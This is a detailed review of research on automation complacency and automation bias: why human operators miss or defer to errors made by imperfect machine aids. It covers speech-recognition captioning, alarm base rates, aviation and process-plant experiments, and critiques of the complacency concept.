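# Automation complacency and imperfect machine aids: when partial automation helps human operators and when it adds burden

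## Machine aids, their errors and the people who check them

Automation complacency is the habit of checking a machine less often than some standard requires, so that the person in charge misses its failures or notices them late. It is one of several problems that arise when a machine does part of a job and a person is responsible for all of it. Many people now work this way. Moderators review posts that software has flagged, doctors weigh suggested diagnoses, and programmers read machine-written code. The machine is usually right, which makes it worth using, and the person is there to catch its errors.

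Captioners turn speech into text for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. At live events, professional captioners typically use stenography or "re-speaking", which means repeating the speaker's words into a speech recogniser and correcting the output. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) point out in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* that trained captioners are scarce and expensive, while automatic captions are cheap and already built into widely used software. A captioner who receives a recorded lecture with a machine transcript can correct the transcript, or delete it and type the lecture from scratch.

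Transcribing a recording from scratch can take more than five times its length, according to *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency* (2016), so a one-hour lecture may take most of a working day. Correcting a good machine draft is quicker, but the paper's experiments found that correcting a bad one can take longer than starting from scratch. The captioner has to check every line against the sound, work out what the machine misheard, delete it and type the right words. The paper also raises the possibility that transcribers may not realise when a draft is too poor to be worth keeping. They find out how bad it is mainly by working through it, after much of the time has already been spent.

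The speech recogniser in this example is an *aid*, a machine that does part of a task or advises on it while a person stays responsible for the result. The captioner is its *operator*, the person who uses, monitors or corrects it. The *correction burden* is the time and attention the operator spends finding and fixing the aid's errors.

### Counting the errors in a transcript

Speech researchers usually grade a transcript by its *word error rate*. They count the words that the recogniser substituted, dropped or inserted, and divide by the number of words spoken. Suppose a doctor dictates a sentence of ten words:

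"The patient should take two tablets every morning before breakfast."

The recogniser produces:

"Patient should take ten tablets in every morning before breakfast."

It has dropped "the", put "ten" in place of "two" and inserted "in". That makes three errors over ten spoken words, a word error rate of 30%. (Strictly, the count is the smallest number of such edits that turns one text into the other. Inserted words count as errors but do not add to the number of words spoken, so a really wretched transcript can score above 100%.)

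The measure counts a missing "the" or a stray "in" as heavily as "ten" in place of "two", though only the last could put the patient in hospital. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a key problem, because the measure ignores how much each word contributes to understanding the text. They add that researchers often remove punctuation and capital letters before counting, although punctuation can also affect comprehension.

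The word error rate also doesn't measure how hard an error is to find. Anyone who reads the line will notice the stray "in". But "ten tablets" is normal English, and only someone who is listening to the recording or knows the drug has reason to question it. Two transcripts with the same word error rate can therefore take very different amounts of work to correct.

Even so, the measure remains standard. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public ranking of speech recognisers, had used it to compare 86 models from 26 organisations by March 2026, though the accompanying paper says that a single metric is not enough. A benchmark score also may not predict how well a recogniser will do on a captioner's next job, because background noise, specialist vocabulary or an unfamiliar accent can make it much less accurate than its published figure.

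### Why a good alarm can be mostly wrong

Errors in a transcript occur in individual words, but many other aids classify whole cases as suspect or sound. The basic measure of these aids is *reliability*, the share of cases they classify correctly. An aid can fail to signal a problem that exists, which is a *miss*, or signal one that does not, which is a *false alarm*. The number of each that the operator encounters depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of cases that contain a problem.

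Suppose an aid screens 1,000 cases, such as scans, posts or bank payments. Twenty have something wrong, so the base rate is 2%. The aid correctly classifies 95% of both the bad cases and the sound ones.

| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid raises an alarm | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Aid stays silent | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 alarms, 49 (72%) are false, even though the aid is working normally and is right 95% of the time. It wrongly flags only one sound case in twenty, but there are 980 sound cases and just 20 bad ones.

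The general rule is short. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the share of problems that the aid catches and *f* for the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are true is then

*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In the table, the share of alarms that are true is 0.019 / 0.068, or about 28%. If problems made up 20% of cases instead of 2%, 83% of the same aid's alarms would be true. If they made up one case in a thousand, fewer than 2% would be.

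Car crashes are rare compared with the number of moments at which a collision-warning system could go off. Because of this, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) concluded in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, only a small proportion of warnings could be real even if the system were sensitive and gave few false alarms per opportunity. They also noted that drivers dislike false warnings.

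A single reliability figure does not show any of this. A machine that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right in 980 of the 1,000 cases above, or 98%, which is better than the aid in the table.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the aid signals, but the aid will then miss more problems. Suppose false alarms fall from 49 to 10, and the aid now catches only 14 of the 20 problems. Most alarms are then true (14 out of 24), but the aid misses six problems instead of one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed problem is and on what the operator would actually have done with the extra alarms.

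Researchers call acting on an aid's alarm *compliance* and holding back when the aid is silent *reliance*. With the aid in the table, an operator who investigates every alarm does so needlessly 49 times out of 68, while one who accepts every silence is wrong once in 932 cases. Long experience with this aid could therefore leave an operator inclined to dismiss its alarms and never check when it is silent, and the aid's record would partly justify both habits.

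### How the machine's error becomes the person's

Researchers call it an *omission error* when an operator misses a problem because the aid did not point it out, and a *commission error* when an operator acts on the aid's wrong advice. For example, the captioner's software might underline words it rates as uncertain and propose replacements. The captioner makes an omission error by passing over an incorrect "ten" that has no underline, and a commission error by accepting a wrong replacement for a correct word. The single miss in the table is an opportunity for an omission error, and each of the 49 false alarms is an opportunity for a commission error, though a careful operator can still avoid them all.

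People fail to catch a machine aid's errors for at least two reasons. One is automation complacency, which means not checking enough. A complacent captioner, for example, has stopped comparing the transcript with the sound. Another is *automation bias*, which means giving an aid's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. A captioner with this bias plays the recording, hears "two", sees "ten" on the screen and leaves it because they think the machine probably heard better.

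*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a real example of each, although it classes both as automation bias. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, stopped checking the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system when he tried it in 2016. He admitted in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits, absorbed in messages and calls. At the British Post Office, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. There was plenty of evidence against the system, but people preferred to believe the unlikely story that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud rather than accept that the software was at fault.

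Complacency and automation bias are harder to tell apart in practice than on paper. If "ten tablets" survives into the finished transcript, a reader can't tell whether the captioner failed to listen or listened and deferred to the machine. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention, and reports that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The term's usage also varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, and includes both overlooked problems and bad advice followed among its results. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also uses the term, and requires that high-risk systems reach their users in a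 form that lets human overseers stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

### Misuse and disuse

Complacency and bias are both ways of relying on a machine too much, but people can also rely on it too little. Two widely used terms for these failings come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is relying on automation when one should not, and it can appear as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped.

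They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which they explained by the arithmetic in the table. Designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the problem is. Nearly all the alarms are then false, and operators stop responding to them or find a way to silence them.

A railway accident ten years earlier is an example. On 4 January 1987, three freight locomotives ran past a stop signal at Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak passenger train, and 16 people died. The lead locomotive had a whistle to alert the crew to its cab signals, but someone had muted it, so it could have given little help even to an attentive crew. *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94* (1988), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, lists the muting as a contributing factor. The board attributed the accident mainly to the freight engineer's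 impairment from marijuana and to the failure of the railways and their regulator to ensure that every train on the line had automatic backup devices.

Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for how people will then perform, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. A captioner who now only corrects the recogniser's errors may have such a job. The distinction matters for blame because abuse can promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

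Labels such as misuse and disuse depend on how far the operator *should* have relied on the aid, and a single bad outcome does not settle that. The operator who accepts 932 silences, and so overlooks the one problem the aid missed, may have been careless or may have relied on the aid reasonably and been unlucky. Telling which requires knowing how reliable the aid is, how much effort checking takes and how much harm a miss can do. Researchers now apply the same terms to machines that use other machines. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses them to ask whether a language model that looks for security holes in software relies too heavily on a scanning tool's assurances.

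### Where in the work the machine steps in

Operators have to check different things depending on which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can help a little or a lot at any stage.

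In captioning, a background-noise filter helps to gather information, and a speech recogniser analyses it by turning the sound into words. Software that suggests replacing "ten" with "two" recommends a decision, and a system that sends its captions straight to the audience's screen carries out an action. Each stage can be automated to different degrees. For example, the system might wait for the captioner to approve every line, publish each line after a few seconds unless the captioner objects, or publish at once and accept corrections afterwards.

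The operator's job is different in each of these arrangements. With a noise filter, the captioner still hears the lecture and chooses every word. With a recommended word, the captioner has to judge whether it is right, which is easy with the recording at hand and rather hard without it. When the system publishes on its own, a reader may see "ten tablets" before the captioner can correct it. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. A captioner who used to type now mostly reads and listens for mistakes, and someone who is good at the old job may not be good at the new one.

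### Four views of the problem

Researchers disagree about why imperfect aids cause trouble and which trouble is worst. Some argue that reliable aids make people poor monitors, because people who rarely see a machine fail stop watching for failures. Others hold that checking less is often sensible, since attention spent on a machine that is nearly always right is taken from other tasks. A third group argues that people lose more by ignoring good aids than by trusting faulty ones. A fourth view, the closest to the captioner's situation, is that an aid helps only when finding and fixing its errors takes less effort than doing the work by hand.

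## The view that reliable aids make poor monitors

The idea that reliable automation makes people worse at monitoring it predates speech recognition good enough for captioners to want to use. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the idea its classic form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controls ran normal operation and an operator stood by for trouble. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers automated plants partly to eliminate human weaknesses, but ended up depending on people in the situations where those weaknesses matter most.

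### What automation leaves behind

Bainbridge starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them. These designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about supporting. The two that matter here are checking that the automatic system is working and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it isn't.

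Taking over requires skill, and physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, in a few moves, while a novice overshoots, corrects, and overshoots the other way. Someone who has spent years monitoring an automatic system may have become a novice again, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Taking over also calls for more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong by the time the operator has to step in.

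Knowledge fades in much the same way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manual plants they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act at once on an automated plant has no time to do this.

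The operator's remaining task is monitoring, and Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

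A plant uses a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more variables, faster, than a person can, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is not clear why that judgement should be good enough to check the computer.

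Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. In 1985, a China Airlines jumbo jet lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for a while, but then the aircraft rolled over and fell thousands of metres before the crew recovered and landed. In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) uses the accident as an example of people failing to monitor a normally reliable system.

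Bainbridge offered few measurements, and her argument combines two processes. Skills decay over months or years, while attention can wander within minutes. An afternoon at a simulator can show only lapses in a student's attention, which is what most of the experiments tested.

### An early result that went the other way

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers. Half the students had an aid that announced these possible collisions. The experimenters warned this group that the aid would miss a few and that backing it up was an important part of their task. It missed two, one about 15 minutes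 into the session and the other near the end.

The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed (two for each of 20 students), and the unaided students caught 36 of 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to grow dependent on the aid and do worse. The aided students did take longer to catch the first conflict, averaging 28 seconds against 14 for the unaided students. By the end of the session the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a gap small enough to be chance. The gap had narrowed mostly because the unaided students had slowed down.

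Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students stayed attentive because they took their role as backup seriously. Ratings of effort and attentiveness were about the same in both groups, which is consistent with that explanation. The researchers cautioned that a two-hour session could not show what happens with a system that hardly ever fails. The screen was also less dull than Bainbridge's argument requires, since something needed a response every three minutes or so.

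### Three tasks at once

The evidence changed when Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people other tasks to do while they monitored automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either about 88% or little more than half. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

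After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied in reliability. When engine monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied.

This offers a second explanation for the 1989 result, because those students had only the radar screen to watch. Organisations often automate a task so that the operator can do something else, but the operators in this experiment stopped noticing failures when they had other tasks to do. Testing an aid with an operator who has no other duties could therefore make it look much safer than it is.

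The advantage of the changing routine is harder to explain. It was not more reliable on average, since it moved between the same two levels. Perhaps people who had seen it get worse kept an eye on it, while those with a constant routine formed an impression early and stopped updating it. (Researchers later considered varying reliability on purpose as a remedy.)

Unreliable aids can also make poor monitors. The 33% covers people whose routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions. In the same year, May, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a range of reliability levels. People caught more failures as the automation became less reliable, but they still did worse than people monitoring by hand, and the experimenters found no level low enough to end complacency. High reliability therefore makes the problem worse, but some of the harm seems to come simply from handing over the task.

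Several failures in half an hour may be unrealistic for real equipment, but operators also missed failures that were rarer. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a session. People with other tasks often missed the failure, and missed it more often late in the session than early. De Waard and colleagues (1999) put drivers in a simulated car that steered and kept its distance automatically. When the system failed to react to a vehicle merging ahead, only about half of the drivers took back control.

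All of these experiments measured how many failures people caught or missed. These counts don't show how often a person should have looked, which is why some critics regard "complacency" as a label for blame.

### When the aid is wrong and the gauges are right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both omission and commission errors in an experiment published in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students flew eight simulated flights containing 100 events, such as passing a point on the map or a gauge entering its red zone, and had to press the right button for each. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

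The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). These misses are omission errors, and the two groups can be compared directly because both faced the same events with no prompt.

The commission errors were worse. On average, students followed the aid's wrong instructions 3.92 times out of six, or 65%, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed them all six times.

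People often quote these figures without mentioning that the aid helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, and those without it to 83.68.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 | −6.19 |
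| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The second row is the difference between the other two. Compared with people working without the aid, its users made about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it was right and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall accuracy once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough, because people might well have checked a worse aid more often. It also counts every event equally, although in a real cockpit missing an engine fire is more serious than missing a radio call.

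The students with the aid also rated the tasks no easier than the others did, and reported as much effort.

The students obeyed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but on the questionnaire they guessed about 81% and 82%. Their answers therefore don't support the idea that they trusted the aid too much, at least in the sense of overrating it. Errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. They answered after the session, though, so some may have been trying to explain their own behaviour.

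Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) sets out the explanations that Skitka and colleagues favoured: people take the route of least mental effort, they slack off when they share a job, as members of a group often do, and they may treat a computer as an authority. Skitka also reports another experiment, in which two-person crews made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

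Pilots did something similar in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the main warning message. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them then shut down an engine when a false message appeared. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

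Wrong advice seems to be more dangerous than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults perfectly over several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. When it disappeared, it was obvious that participants had to diagnose the fault themselves, and they were slower and somewhat less accurate. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell much further. Participants had the same history of perfect help in both cases, so the difference is unlikely to come from how much they had learned to expect failures.

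### How not checking becomes a habit

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to explain complacency and automation bias together in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their model, people differ in their general readiness to rely on machines, and that readiness grows or shrinks with the machine's reliability and consistency and with how much other work competes for attention. Parasuraman and Riley had already named workload, reliability and consistency as influences on monitoring, and the 2010 model combines them in a self-reinforcing process.

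Under these pressures, attention shifts away from the raw information, such as the gauges or the sound of the lecture. Operators may stop looking, or they may look at the right gauge and not notice that it contradicts the aid. Because of this second possibility, forcing people to open a window or click on a reading doesn't guarantee that they have checked it.

When an operator checks the aid less, usually nothing bad happens, because the aid is right. The operator has saved some effort without visible harm and is likely to check a little less next time. This feedback loop continues until a failure has consequences that the operator notices, after which the operator relies on the aid less and checks it more.

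The loop could be strong. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 200 outputs on average, and the operator can discover its errors only by checking. An operator who checks every output will find an error about once every 200 outputs. One who checks a random tenth of them will find an error only about once every 2,000. If the second operator judges the aid by how often they find errors, its error rate will seem to be a tenth of what it is, because they no longer check most of its outputs.

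The model accounts for the attentive radar students, who had no competing task, and for the difference between steady and changing reliability. But Skitka's students underestimated their aid, which suggests that the loop does not need to work through people's beliefs about the machine. People may drop a check out of habit, because skipping it has had no bad consequences, however they would rate the aid on a questionnaire. The model also includes so many influences that it can explain almost any result after the fact, but it is less good at predicting how much a particular aid will reduce people's checking.

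### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who worked with Parasuraman, extends the argument from whether operators have an aid to how much the aid does. In the four-stage framework of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, automation does more when it acts at a later stage or takes over more of any one stage. For instance, a cockpit collision-avoidance system that orders a climb does more than one that only shows nearby aircraft.

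Wickens calls the claim the lumberjack analogy. The more the machine does, the more it helps while it works and the more it hurts when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The harm should be greatest at the first failure, which nobody expects. Wickens explains the harm much as Bainbridge does: people are slow to notice that something is wrong, do not understand what the machine was doing, and have lost the skill to do the job themselves. People remember their own actions better than those they watch, so an operator who no longer chooses what to do loses track of the situation.

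A University of Michigan experiment with a simulated robotic arm illustrates this claim. Participants moved the arm past obstacles by hand, by following an orange guidance line, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. The guidance was perfect for six trials. On the seventh, it had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and a proximity warning also failed. Participants using the autopilot performed best in the routine trials and worst in the seventh. The line alone also helped in the routine trials but did little harm in the seventh, presumably because participants who still had to steer had more reason to notice the table.

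Wickens presents broader evidence in the same talk, from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers had reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by how much the machine did and then by how well people performed. They treated conditions as tied where the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from +1 (more automation always went with better performance) to −1 (always with worse), and averaged the results across experiments.

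The average was +0.51 for routine work, over 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, over nine experiments. Both differed significantly from zero. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, though Wickens describes that effect as weak. Of the 12 experiments that asked people how hard they were working, six found less effort with more automation, four found no difference, and two found more effort.

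The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In captioning, this is roughly the step from underlining a doubtful word to proposing a replacement. The averages in these experiments were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The analysts concluded that people should keep some part in decisions if their ability to take over matters. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two numbers.

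There are other reasons to be a little cautious about the claim. Ranks give the direction of an effect but not its size, so an employer cannot use the meta-analysis to estimate how much worse the fall in performance will be. Students took part in all but four of the experiments, and control-room studies with working operators have found evidence against the claim. In the −0.34 figure, "failure" means that the automation stopped and people took over. A captioner's speech recogniser rarely stops, but it may produce fluent text with "ten" where the speaker said "two", which is closer to the wrong diagnosis in the 2015 experiment than to a breakdown.

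Even if the claim is entirely right, people should not necessarily automate less. If a more automated system gains *G* on each case where the machine works, loses *L* on each case where it fails, and fails in a share *p* of cases, then moving to it is a net gain on average whenever (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. If the machine fails once in 10,000 cases, the loss from a failure has to be 9,999 times the routine gain for the two to cancel out. The loss could easily be that large for an aircraft, but it never will be for a missed comma.

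## The view that checking less is often a sensible use of attention

Operators can decide how much to check an automated system by weighing gains against losses, as designers do when deciding how much to automate, and the result can favour checking less. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who both studied how people supervise automated systems, made this argument in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003.

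Moray and Inagaki objected to the usual way of diagnosing complacency, which was to count the failures people missed and conclude that those who missed more had become complacent. They argued that experimenters must first work out how often an ideal operator would have checked, then show that the person checked less. Moray called an operator complacent for checking less often than the optimal rate, sceptical for checking more often, and "eutactic" (roughly, well-ordered) for checking at that rate. Counting misses, as in the 1993 monitoring experiment, does not distinguish these three cases.

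One reason is that even an optimal checker will miss some failures. Suppose an operator has ten equally important displays and can read one per second. If the operator reads them in order, each display is read once every ten seconds. The operator will then miss 60% of warnings that last four seconds, because they start and end between readings, and no other order would catch more of them on average.

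Moray and Inagaki also thought the word was unfair. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault. In the example above, whoever gave one person ten displays and four-second warnings ensured that most warnings would go unseen.

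### When a check is worth making

For an aid that produces one output at a time, the standard is fairly easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *L* the extra loss if the error gets through, *d* the chance that a check catches it, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays on average when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error wastes 100 minutes of someone's time. If 1% of outputs contain an error, a check saves 0.01 × 100 × 0.8 = 0.8 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes. If 5% contain an error, it saves 4 minutes on average and is worth doing. At an error rate of 2.5%, a check saves as much time as it takes.

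| Per 100 outputs | 1% contain an error | 5% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check them all | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Loss that checking prevents | 80 minutes | 400 minutes |
| Better policy | Check none | Check all |
| Errors that get through under that policy | 1 | 1 |

The last row supports Moray's point. The operator who checks nothing and the one who checks everything are both doing the right thing, and they let through the same number of errors, so an employer who saw only the finished work could not tell them apart.

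Each check takes attention that the operator could have used for something else, so they give up more by checking when they are busy. This would explain why people in the 1993 experiment caught nearly all the failures when they had no other task, since they gave up almost nothing by looking at the engines.

The rule as written does not account for what operators learn about *p* by checking. An operator who correctly stops checking at a 1% error rate will not find out if a software update raises it to 5%. Occasional spot checks help, but they reveal such a change slowly. An operator who checks one output in twenty makes 50 checks per 1,000 outputs, which would find two errors on average at the higher rate and 0.4 at the lower one. The operator could easily see no errors in 50 checks and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Checking less can therefore be sensible on each occasion and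 still leave the operator badly informed about the machine's error rate.

### When someone else bears the loss

The rule also depends on whose loss counts. Suppose that of the 100 minutes lost to an error, the operator loses only 10, perhaps dealing with a complaint, and other people lose the rest. At a 5% error rate, a check now saves the operator 0.05 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.4 minutes on average but still takes 2. Checking would save the operator time only if they expected errors in more than a quarter of outputs, although it saves time for everyone combined when the error rate is above 2.5%.

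A captioner paid a flat fee per lecture is in roughly this position. The captioner does the checking, but a deaf student who reads "ten tablets" bears most of the harm. Skipping the check may be sensible for the captioner and bad for the student, so calling it "rational" does not settle whether it is acceptable. The label does suggest looking at how the captioner is paid before blaming their character.

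Distorted incentives can also lead operators to check too much. If an employer punished each error as though it lost 300 minutes, the operator would check even at a 1% error rate, spending 2 minutes each time to prevent an average loss of 0.8 minutes. In Moray's terms, the operator would be a sceptic.

### A standard for a flight simulator

Monitoring several displays at once is harder to analyse than checking single outputs, because the operator must keep deciding where to look. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard for how an operator should divide attention. They modelled a flight simulation in which the operator has several tasks and a machine handles one of them. "Sampling" means looking at a display to get its current reading. The model assigns a penalty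 to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, so researchers can find the way with the lowest penalty and measure how far a real person departs from it.

The optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising, because the error rate matters a great deal in the simple rule above. A model can produce this result if, for example, it bases how often to look on how quickly a reading can change, which doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. The model therefore doesn't justify watching a reliable machine less.

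Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, as one would expect if they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for the poor overall performance, presumably because growing complacency should have made monitoring worse.

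That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The trend is evidence against a feedback loop in which each uneventful lapse encourages another, but people could still start by checking far too little and be checking too little at the end. The method is the more lasting contribution, because the dispute is now about how far people's behavior was from a stated optimum, which researchers can calculate.

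### Paying people to check a maze

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, they should check more when checking becomes easier or correct answers pay more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to choose the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. People working alone in pilot tests were right 83.5% of the time, so accepting every suggestion would have reduced accuracy only slightly.

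The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. When people saw only the AI's suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Checking a suggestion meant solving the maze, and bigger mazes take longer.

Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could check the answer by following the route. The highlighting made no clear difference on easy mazes, which were already quick to solve, but it reduced overreliance on hard mazes (50 by 50). The researchers had also expected a reduction on medium mazes but did not find one.

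Making the explanation harder to use removed the benefit. A second study gave the route as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which people had to trace on the maze themselves. They over-relied more than people with the highlighted route, and about as much as people with no explanation. In a third, exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version.

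The fourth study varied the reward by having each of its 114 participants do some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so catching every error would have earned an average of about a quarter of a cent per maze at the low rate and 12.5 cents at the high one. At the usual pay in these studies, $4 for 20 minutes, those gains would justify less than one second of checking per maze at the low rate and nearly 40 seconds at the high one.

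The highlighted route seems to have affected overreliance more than the fiftyfold rise in the bonus did, with estimated effects of 2.47 and 0.93 in the same study. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that an employer might do better to make errors easier to see than to reward people for finding them.

In the last study, 76 people chose between working with and without the AI's explanation, for different amounts of money. They gave up more pay to have an explanation when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions. They apparently had some sense of how much effort each kind of help would save.

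The bonus result is the best evidence that people choose how much to check, because only the reward changed. The highlighting results are more ambiguous. A line through a wall makes checking easier, but it also makes people more likely to notice the error even if they had no intention of checking. In the rule's terms, it lowers *c* and raises *d*.

The explanations were also unusually good, because they exposed every error. A line through the wall showed that the aid was wrong, but a speech recogniser that writes "ten" for "two" gives no such sign. The studies show only that people adjust their checking in the right direction, and someone who checks a little more when the stakes rise fiftyfold may still be checking much too little.

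### Is complacency a folk model?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two safety researchers, took the criticism further than Moray. He wanted a standard by which to judge complacency, whereas they doubted that the concept explained anything. In *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004), they used it as their main example of a folk model, a piece of everyday psychology that passes for science. They made three charges:

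- It replaces one label with another. Saying that a captioner missed "ten tablets" through complacency sounds like an explanation, but it doesn't break the problem down into things anyone can measure, such as how often the captioner replayed the sound.
- Nothing can refute it. If the only sign of complacency is a missed failure, then every miss confirms it and no observation counts against it.
- People stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover.

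Accident investigations partly support these charges. Aerossurance notes that a common scheme for classifying human error in accidents lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers back to 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of them. In a 2015 near miss at Doncaster, a team walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done so earlier that day without trouble. No machine was doing their job for them, so laboratory findings about monitoring automation do little to explain why they took the risk.

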